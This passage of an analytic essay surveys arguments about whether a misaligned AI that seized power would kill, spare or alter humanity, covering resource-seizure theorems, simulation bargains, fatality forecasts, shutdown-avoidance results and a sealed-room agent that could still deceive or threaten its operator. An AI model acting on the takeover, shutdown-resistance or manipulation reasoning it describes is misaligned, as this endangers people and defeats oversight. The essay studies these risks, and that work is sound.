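The impatient ASI robs people of everything, and the moderately patient one taxes them. The most patient one replaces them with machines, because it is willing to wait for the machines to make up for the resources it put into them. Patience protects people when the agent can only live off their work, but endangers them once it has a better use for the land. Thompson's list therefore needs to allow for a patient agent that can replace the people it rules.

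### Dependence, law and knowledge

At first, an AI system needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. But it has a reason to end that dependence, and it could pay workers to build and train the machines that replace them, as some workers already do. Because an AI might become powerful before it can do everything humans do, it could have control for a time while still needing human workers. How it treated everyone else during that time would depend on how many workers it needed and what they demanded.

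Law might make cooperation last longer. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. A paperclip maximiser with such rights could buy wire and run factories without attacking anyone. Critics reply that it could make even more paperclips if it also started a pandemic. Supporters hope that suitable laws would leave most agents with no strong reason to harm people, but they don't claim that this would restrain every possible agent.

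Such laws would restrain an indifferent agent only while breaking them would leave it worse off. That could remain true even after humans lost power if many AI systems relied on the same laws to protect their property from one another, because an AI that robbed humans might alarm the others. However, the AIs might be able to agree on rules that protected only themselves. Humans would be safer if their property rights were hard to separate from those of the AIs.

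The agent could also learn from what people know and from studying them. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Shulman objects that the essay ignores humans' possible scientific value. Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, so they could help the agent predict what others would be like. But the agent would need to learn each fact only once, and it could learn a great deal from records, brain scans and a few small populations. Humans' scientific value might therefore be a reason to keep some of them alive, but not most.

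### Buyers and watchers elsewhere

Shulman mentions another reason to spare humans, which is uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. An AI that conquers the Earth can't rule out later meeting a stronger being that might treat it according to how it treated humans. Even a small chance of this could matter, because the AI would gain so little from killing people. But it would need some reason to think that a stronger being would reward mercy, rather than be indifferent to it or prefer an AI that wasted nothing.

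Christiano describes a way for humans to give an indifferent AI a reason to spare them. If humanity develops AI safely and comes to control a large part of the universe, it could simulate AIs that believe they have defeated humanity, and give real resources to those that treat their simulated humans kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations. David Matolcsi's September 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses this kind of argument.

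Suppose an AI that spares the Earth gives up a billionth of the universe if its victory is real, but earns a millionth of a universe if it is being tested. If it puts the chance of a test at 1%, its expected gain from sparing people is about ten times its expected loss. It should spare them whenever it thinks that chance is above roughly one in a thousand.

The argument requires that humans survive often enough to run such tests, and that they keep rewarding AIs that pass. If humanity has almost no chance of surviving anywhere, there will be few such simulations. The AI must also care about resources outside what may be a simulation, and expect fewer tests that reward the opposite behaviour.

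Christiano also appeals to evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that if the universe contains many agents who reason alike, each should treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Each agent therefore has a reason to help with what the others value. He thinks this would make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. Soares replies that the idea has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

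Soares takes the possibility of alien buyers more seriously, and finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and later sell them to aliens. He isn't highly confident that humanity would be denied even a small future, such as one on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he thinks that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually want to know why it wouldn't leave them alone, and an AI that scans everyone's brain and uses up their bodies has not left them alone. Another participant in the discussion describes relying on helpful aliens as what people do after they lose all hope of solving the problem directly.

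These possibilities have affected some people's forecasts. One participant, citing arguments about trade and the chance that AIs would be slightly kind, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. They later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. These figures do not count cases where the AI preserves people's brains and revives them later.

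These deals only work if someone cares enough about humans to pay the AI. A reader asked Soares why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo. The reader suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so some might care about humans even if the average one does not.

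## Very slight concern for humans would be enough

An AI that put a little terminal value on human survival would have a reason to spare humans even if no aliens rewarded it for doing so. Christiano thinks the whole dispute depends on such slight preferences, because even a very faint wish for people to live, or for them to die, would outweigh the billionth or trillionth of its resources that an AI might gain by killing them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he complained that neither the essay nor Soares's earlier writing addressed whether an AI would have such a wish.

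Theorem 3, on agents that care somewhat about a region, gives the threshold. Suppose that everything an AI could ever obtain is worth a trillion points to it, and that sparing humans would lose it 1 of those points. Suppose it also gives v points to human survival. It then chooses between two totals:

- Taking the Earth: 10¹²
- Sparing humans: 10¹² − 1 + v

The AI spares humans if v is above 1. An AI with v = 2 would spare them, although it values their survival at only two trillionths of everything else it could have. An AI with v = 0.5 would prefer humans to survive, other things being equal, but would still take the Earth. An AI with v = −2 would kill people even if it gained no resources. If sparing humans loses the AI a billionth of its resources, which is Christiano's higher guess, v would have to be above 1,000.

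For an AI that doesn't want people dead, the resources change the decision only if v is between 0 and 1. Complete indifference could still be likely, even though this range is tiny compared with a trillion, because v is 0 for any AI that has no preference about whether humans survive. A machine built only to prove a theorem, for example, gives human survival exactly 0 points. Christiano's argument therefore also needs a reason to expect that an AI would form some preference about humans.

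### Why an AI might care

Christiano uses money to show how little a trillionth is. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, or just over a millionth of a cent per person. He thinks most people and societies would give up far more than that for all sorts of aims, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

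He expects something similar of an AI because of how its preferences would form. Humans made it, it has dealt with them, and at first sight they were an important power in its world, so there are many ways it could come to care about them slightly. He also suspects that most minds have messy preferences rather than one simple goal. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of slight concern to 50%, but not to 10%.

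In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively set aside much more than a millionth of their resources for whatever weak creatures exist. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone aiming for it, so it could also appear in AI systems even though developers can't reliably instil it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing and to behave in ways people like. A preference that uses only a trillionth of an agent's resources is too small for training to remove as wasteful.

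Humans are only one example, and Yudkowsky thinks their kindness has unusual causes. According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky lists about ten, including people's need to trade favours, their use of empathy to understand one another, and religion. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes it less likely that humans are exceptional. One die often lands on a 1 or a 6, but the total of ten dice is usually near 35. Similarly, if human kindness is the sum of many factors, another species would have a different mix but would probably end up with a similar total. This argument works better for evolved aliens than for an AI, because training might involve quite different factors.

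Christiano found one objection to his view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were smart enough to work out when kindness was wasteful, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. He thinks this difference matters only if kindness puts a system at a disadvantage during training, but he agrees that enough such training would eventually remove the kindness. Competition between AI systems could later have the same effect if systems that used no resources on humans grew faster and produced more successors.

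Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, also expects that some concern for humans could arise without much deliberate effort. A reader of his essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance that an AI that took over would care about humans for their own sake at about 1%. The reader argues that such concern would require much of the work on the AI's values to succeed, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. Greenblatt, in later comments on the essay, puts the chance at about 35%, counting only concern strong enough for the AI to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources. The reader is right that a takeover would be evidence that the AI's values are bad, but the 1% figure depends on concern being hard to get by accident.

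### Concern that takes the wrong form

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem (giving an AI the goals its makers intend). He means concern that would last after the AI became extremely capable and reflected on its own values. A weaker system's good behaviour is little evidence of such lasting concern.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But he notes that people who decided to preserve the natural environment might still change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a similar attitude to humanity might replace people with improved copies, which Soares does not count as sparing anyone.

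Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI has millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want". They argue that its other preferences would probably distort this one, and that even undistorted it could mean many things. The AI might grant everyone's wishes, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and mainly expect that an AI would never get even this close.

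Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If people were trying to help some creatures who hated the plan, most would try something else. Helpers who respect autonomy don't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection, and certainly don't need one to avoid killing them. Another participant added that a helper afraid of doing harm could leave the creatures alone.

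Soares worried about a different failure, in which the creatures might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become beings that understood friendship. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans in a direction it preferred instead of killing them. He gave this at least one chance in a thousand.

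Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive reflection. He expects that he would eventually see no reason to favour the minds that were alive in 2022 over better ones that could have existed. An AI that reasoned this way might care about human-like minds without wanting to preserve the existing ones. Christiano replied that this is really a claim about humans, and he doesn't believe that people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for long enough.

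Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that concern can go badly wrong, but several of them still leave people alive. An AI that forced the values of the 2020s on humanity forever would be a terrible ruler, but it would have no reason to burn the biosphere. The examples therefore give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that humans would survive. Habryka's argument gives more reason to doubt survival, because an AI that cared only about having the best possible human-like minds would see the existing ones as taking up room.

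### A small share or a small preference

"Caring slightly" can mean that an agent would give up a small share of everything it has, or only a small fixed amount. The difference matters a great deal when the agent has enormous resources. One of Greenblatt's critics asks readers to suppose that delaying expansion long enough to preserve the Earth would lose the AI one galaxy out of a billion, which is a tiny share but about a hundred billion stars.

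Suppose the AI values galaxies in proportion to their number. It will then spare humans only if it values them more than a whole galaxy. It could value them as much as a hundred million stars and still let them die, and a larger universe would not make it more willing to spare them. The critic compares this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it into apples.

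Now suppose that each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before. If the AI's utility is the natural logarithm of its number of galaxies G, plus w if humans survive, it will spare them when

w > ln(10⁹) − ln(10⁹ − 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹.

A weight of about a billionth is now enough, and the required weight falls as the universe gets bigger. So the claim that great wealth makes mercy easy depends on the shape of the agent's preferences.

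Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small share. He thinks this kind of motive is fairly natural and says that even people who mostly judge actions by total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another critic calls this a human insensitivity to scale that would probably make an advanced mind less capable. Greenblatt doesn't find it obvious that every advanced mind would care only about the final arrangement of matter.

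An AI might also respect other beings' boundaries without valuing human survival as an outcome. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* expects such a motive to form in an AI whose messy values come from human culture. The AI would have a reason not to violate the boundaries of existing humans, but no reason to create more. This restraint doesn't depend on how many galaxies the AI could gain by abandoning it.

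An agent that gives away some of its resources still can't support every cause, as Yudkowsky argued about Bernard Arnault in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. There are far more than a trillion possible causes, so an AI couldn't give a trillionth of its resources to each, and humans would get a share only if it chose them. If Christiano's reasons for expecting concern are sound, the AI is much more likely to choose humans than a random cause, because humans made it and wrote most of what it learned from.

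Small preferences can also be hostile. One participant asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences favoring the weak wouldn't have another trillionth for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano found it quite plausible that an AI would want things for humans that they did not want, and said he was disputing only the idea that it wouldn't care at all. In the points used earlier, v is the sum of every preference that bears on human survival, so it could be negative, even without malice. Greenblatt's critic imagines an AI that slightly wants to devote the whole Earth to curing cancer, or to making rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replies that the AI could do something like that to the planet and still keep people alive using very few resources.

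### How humans treat other species

Both sides appeal to how humans treat animals, the nearest thing to a real case of a powerful species living alongside weaker ones. The evidence is mixed. People and their livestock now outweigh wild land mammals many times over, and farms take up nearly half of the habitable land. Since 1500, about 1% of mammal species have died out, and many of the rest survive in a small part of their former range. But the world also spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of its income.

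Christiano can fairly say that humans are not indifferent to other species, since a thousandth of income is about a billion times the trillionth that his argument requires. His opponents can fairly reply that this concern has not prevented the losses. But protecting wild animals usually means giving up land that people want for farms and houses, which is far more than a trillionth of what they have. So we can't infer from the losses how humans would behave if they could spare every species by giving up almost nothing.

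The dodo comes closer to that case. Sailors who landed on Mauritius had little to gain from its extinction, and the pigs and rats they brought did much of the damage by eating eggs. Keeping those animals aboard would have been fairly easy if anyone had thought the birds worth the trouble. But a little concern doesn't help a creature if nobody notices that it is in danger. A superintelligence would be much less likely to overlook eight billion people, although it might still put off protecting them.

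People spend money on conservation, but a critic of Christiano points out that they put far more resources into meat, cheese and eggs than into animal welfare. Most people who eat meat bear the animals no ill will, and many would say that they care about them. In the terms of Theorem 3, their gain is larger than their concern. This supports Christiano's view that the outcome depends on how the two amounts compare, but it also shows that concern gives little reassurance when the gain is large.

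The history of dogs fits Soares's worry about altered copies. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a few hundred thousand wolves. People have mostly been fond of the version they bred to suit themselves, including breeds that struggle to breathe. Yudkowsky and Soares think even committed conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and painful parasites from nature if they could. In that case, concern for nature as a whole would not protect those species.

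On some accounts, a forecast is best started from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects such classes for the danger from superhuman AI, but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. One difference from the history of other species is that wild animals did not make the humans who went on to threaten them, whereas humans are the ones making AI, and Christiano thinks this gives humans a better chance.

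### Estimates of how many people would die

There is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will kill off humanity (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The estimates below are personal guesses, and all of them assume that an AI takeover has happened, so none is the overall chance that AI will kill people.

| Forecaster | Date | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
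| Greenblatt | By May 2024 | 40% chance that more than half of people die, 20% that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt | September 2025 | Half of people die on average, 25% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt | By January 2026 | 35% chance that more than half die from industrial growth, 25% chance of something like extinction |
| Levin | First half of 2026 | 89% of people die on average |

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could come from its own values or from other beings that would pay it to do so. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to about 70%.

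A small motive could fail to protect humans if the AI were impatient and considered a month's delay far worse than losing a millionth of its future, or if rival AIs were racing and couldn't agree to slow down. The AI might also never get round to acting on the motive. Greenblatt notes that human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, though AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

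After allowing for the chance of a stronger motive, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction. He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5% for the fighting and killing during the takeover itself, which brings the total to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

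Slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI that could lose everything would be risking much more than a trillionth of its resources to spare people. Survival in Greenblatt's sense would also not necessarily be pleasant. An AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts the scanned people as alive only if they consent or would accept it on reflection.

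By January 2026 he had become less optimistic. His essay had put the chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of people at about 25%, and he now put the chance that it would kill more than half at about 35%. He said in the discussion of the essay that much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. Some of the disagreement between forecasters is therefore about what counts as death rather than what they expect an AI to do.

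John Clark Levin, who published his own estimate in response to Greenblatt's, expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. In his view, billions would die in the crossfire and billions survive only if the AI cared enough about humans to choose a gentler takeover, but too little to mind the deaths it caused. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill a middling share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully, because current systems that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona.

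Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. These figures include futures with no takeover. If the first two groups contain nearly all the takeovers, and about half of people die in the second, then a takeover kills 33 of every 37 people on average, which matches his 89%. He therefore gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone. The comparison with airliners doesn't justify this, because it makes middling death tolls unlikely without showing whether a takeover is more likely to kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. His estimate depends instead on his claim that people would fight back, which is weakest when the AI is so far ahead that resistance would be no threat to it.

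## Whether real agents would be open-ended maximisers

Theorem 2 applies only to an agent that could do better elsewhere with more resources. A builder who has finished his bridge and wants nothing else would leave the hill alone, even if he did not care about the people living on it. Some people expect real AI systems to resemble this builder, because their goals may be easy to complete or because they may refuse to pursue any one goal at the expense of everything else.

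### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power helps agents with many different goals, but denies that they will therefore seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent can also want some money or power without being willing to sacrifice everything else for more. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but doesn't want to rule the world. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, and he argues that the leading theorems about power-seeking don't show this.

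In the 2015 model, Theorems 1 and 2 concern an agent that doesn't care about a region at all. Thorstad finds their conclusion unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Theorem 3 shows that agents that do care about a region will sometimes move resources out of it for the sake of another. Most governments do this too, and Thorstad says the theorem gives no reason to expect transfers large enough to disempower humanity.

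This is a good objection to a claim about agents in general. It matters less for an agent that is indifferent to humans, because it has no competing values like those that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. His objections therefore bear mainly on how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

He thinks designers could easily avoid it. In the Bit Universe, the weight w that the agent puts on the human region comes from outside the model, presumably from its designers, who could make w large. The agent would then move resources into the human region. But a large weight helps people only if the agent also wants the region in the state they prefer. When the inhabitants liked 010 best, an agent with a high w still rewrote their region to 111.

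Thorstad also suggests capping the agent's utility, making it risk-averse, or giving it rules against certain acts. A cap doesn't avoid Theorem 2, because every set in that model is finite, so utility already has a maximum. A cap would only make the agent less willing to gamble for more. Risk aversion could deter an agent from attacking people, but could also give it a reason to gather reserves.

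He also suggests having the agent estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be a moral catastrophe, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose an ordinary plan has a utility of 1 and a γ of 0.99, while seizing the planet has a utility of 1,000 and a γ of 0.01. Multiplying by γ gives 0.99 for the ordinary plan and 10 for the seizure, so the agent still seizes the planet. Multiplying by γ² gives 0.98 and 0.1, so the agent chooses the ordinary plan. But if the seizure had a utility of 100,000, multiplying by γ² would give 10, and the agent would again seize the planet.

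Thorstad's alternative is to ignore every act whose γ is below some threshold, which would exclude the seizure however much it was worth. The agent's safety would then depend on how accurately it estimates γ. An agent that searches millions of plans for the most valuable one above the threshold may well pick a plan whose γ it has overestimated.

Thorstad also complains more generally of what he calls the wise fool problem. Writers on AI risk imagine a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. But an agent could predict exactly what people would object to and still give their objections no weight. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing must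 argue for it. That is fair, although the 2015 theorems only show what follows if it is missing.

His sharpest example concerns a different theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more states within reach. Researchers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. For example, if an agent could either shut down or settle in one of three running states, and the rewards for all four were drawn at random from the same distribution, shutdown would be best only a quarter of the time.

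Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and the rest of the world had three, then by the same calculation the agent would go to Dreamland 97% of the time. A sophisticated agent might notice that these states are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to what it will do about shutdown. If the agent doesn't notice, its designers can make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. This is a serious problem for arguments that count states, but the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't depend on counting them.

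### What random desires would favour

Another way to test instrumental convergence is to assume nothing about what an agent wants and see which choices become more likely. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, does this for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. A desire function gives each possible world a number, and Gallow picks the function at random under three conditions:

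- Every world has the same average value.
- A value is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.
- Learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options the chances can differ, but in any realistic decision with n options she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one, which is a quarter for three options and an eighth for four.

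Gallow finds three biases. If the random values follow a normal distribution, Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one world is worth exactly what that world is worth, which may be very high or very low. An act that could produce any of four worlds with equal probability is worth the average of four values, and averages tend to be middling. In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

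√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. This is 1 for the certain act and 1/2 for the act with four equally likely results. When there are three or more options, the best one is more likely to come from those with a wide spread. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that the first is her favourite is one in ten. She waits if it isn't, so she waits nine times in ten.

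The remaining bias is towards keeping her own desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose between prizes a and b. If she changes them, she will certainly take a. She therefore compares the better of two random values with a single one, and if all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the stronger claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

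None of these biases clearly leads to human extinction. Killing everyone might leave more to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. A bias towards having more choices is also not a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. She is much more likely to play if she can commit to a plan in advance.

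An act can be unlikely even when an agent is biased towards it. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do it.

Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised cases where the biases conflict, because an act that opens up more choices can also make the future less predictable. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger. He added that the natural place to object was the way the paper distributes probabilities over desires, and asked what distribution critics would use instead.

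There is good reason to object there, because under Gallow's conditions the chance that Sia values any two worlds exactly equally is zero, so she is never indifferent to the Earth. She has a random preference about every detail of every possible future, including whether she took resources to get there. The builder, by contrast, doesn't care what happens to the hill, so taking its stone can only help him. Gallow's results therefore don't contradict Theorem 2, but they show that randomly chosen desires would rarely, if ever, produce the kind of agent it describes.

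The one-off choice also leaves out the later choices that make resources useful. The builder values stone for what he can do with it afterwards, so his decision is more like Sia's choice to wait for the other prizes than her choice between two final acts. But Sia is biased towards waiting only if everything else is equal. If she wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

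### When power is a good predictor

Tarsney also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals, but finds more support for instrumental convergence. He thinks Thorstad and Gallow have mainly shown that the claim that power is a convergent goal is unproven rather than false.

In his setup, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over these outcomes. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions. He draws the agent's utility function at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every set of utility functions of non-zero size, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all the outcomes.

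The agent is more likely to choose one branch over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the larger branch extends the range of what is available in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might extend the range in this way, because they can make an agent more effective at whatever it wants, though he warns that this is an idealisation. The agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the more powerful position.

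Real choices seldom work this way, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that without knowing more about the distribution of goals, one can't rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts what the agent will choose. His example works for any number of outcomes. With four, the agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives its expected utility if it values each outcome at 0 or 1:

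| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Which option gives more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is choosing.

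Tarsney makes an exception for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that much power unless they already expected a very good result or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many powerful agents, where nobody can hope to control everything and trying to is dangerous, the thesis predicts much less. How well it predicts therefore depends partly on whether one AI quickly gains a decisive advantage, as Soares expects, or several compete, as Christiano thinks may happen.

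More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. He says we still need to work out when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

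*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Sharadin, raises a more basic difficulty. The usual argument is that resources "promote" almost any goal, but it leaves "promote" undefined. On one account, promoting a goal means making success more probable. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

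### Any behaviour maximises something

All of these arguments treat an AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. That assumption alone predicts almost nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every possible history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Gallow proves more generally that, in a realistic decision, any available act is the uniquely best choice for infinitely many possible desires.

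Theorem 2 yields a prediction because the 2015 model restricts the utility function to depend only on the states of the regions, so the agent has no preferences about its own actions apart from their effects on those states. Suppose the builder gains 6 by finishing his bridge but values never taking stone without permission at 20. He will leave the hill alone. The theorem does not apply to him, because his utility depends on his actions as well as on the state of the world.

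Some writers argue that training will turn capable systems into expected-utility maximisers, because other kinds of agent can end up accepting sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that such a system has some utility function, which might reward honesty or staying at home.

People who fear open-ended agents can reply that the twitching robot's utility function is contrived. Developers train systems to get results, such as proving theorems, winning games or earning money, rather than to perform an exact sequence of movements, and more resources often improve those results. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what training produces, not on the mathematics of utility. Training for a result might instead produce a system that follows useful habits and never represents the result as a goal.

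### Agents with nothing to gain outside

An agent's designers can also try to ensure that nothing outside a certain area would help it achieve its goal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this based on causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The variables include the agent's decision and its utility. The agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that variable and then to its utility.

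For the builder, one path runs as follows:

decision → stone taken from the hill → bridge → utility

He can therefore have an incentive to take the stone, even though no arrow runs from the final state of the hill to his utility. Another path runs from his decision through the bridge's piers to the flooded meadow but doesn't continue to his utility, so the test can rule out a motive for harm but not harm as a side effect.

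A path in the diagram is necessary for an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. If the hill were too steep to quarry profitably, the builder would have no reason to go there, but the diagram would look the same. The diagram shows only what could matter to the agent, so we need the actual quantities to know whether it does.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses which posts to show people and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click, so the system can have an incentive to change those opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions, the system gains nothing by changing what people think, though it might still do so.

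Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter used a similar idea to design a whole agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who responds to the text it displays and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only the rewards in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time anything it has written can affect the outside world, it can no longer earn those rewards. Seizing a power station would gain it nothing, so Cohen and colleagues present the design as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

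The argument depends on several assumptions. The room must stop the agent from affecting the world during an episode. The agent must care only about the current episode, because one that cared about later rewards could write something in this episode that gave it more power in a later one. It must also learn an accurate model of its situation. If it wrongly believed that events outside the room determined its current rewards, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory, on the assumption that the mistaken models need more. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it applies to the agent's behaviour after enough experience.

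The agent can still influence the operator inside the room, and because the operator decides its rewards, it can have an incentive to flatter, deceive or threaten them. It also has no incentive to make its advice safe to follow after the door opens, unless the operator can tell during the episode whether it is safe. The design removes the agent's reason to take the Earth's resources, but people still have to judge what it tells them and accept that it cannot run a factory or send an email.

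### Goals with a limit

Even the simpler idea of giving an agent a goal it can finish, such as making 100 paperclips, might leave it with a use for the rest of the planet. An agent that maximises the probability of having 100 paperclips can always try to become more certain that it has them.

Suppose each paperclip has a 1% chance of being faulty and the agent's utility is 1 if at least 100 are sound, and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the chance of having enough sound ones:

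| Paperclips made | Chance that at least 100 are sound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 105 | 99.93% |
| 110 | 99.999998% |

The agent has a good reason to make the first few spares but very little reason to make a 111th paperclip. If it values nothing except success, though, even a very small reason is enough. It may also suspect that its counter is broken or that someone will melt the paperclips before the deadline, so it could use more resources to build a second counter and a stronger safe, and to guard the safe. The condition U(b) > u in Theorem 2 holds as long as any of these raises the probability of success at all.

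The agent would behave quite differently if it put even a slight negative value on using resources. Suppose each extra paperclip lowers its utility by a millionth. The 109th paperclip raises the chance of success by about 1.4 millionths, so it is worth making, but the 110th raises it by less than a fifth of a millionth, so the agent stops at 109. If the agent thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that its counter is broken, it might still buy a second counter, but it would not take over a country to protect the paperclips unless doing so used almost nothing it valued. An agent with a limited goal is dangerous in the same way as an unlimited maximiser only if it puts little or no negative value on using resources.

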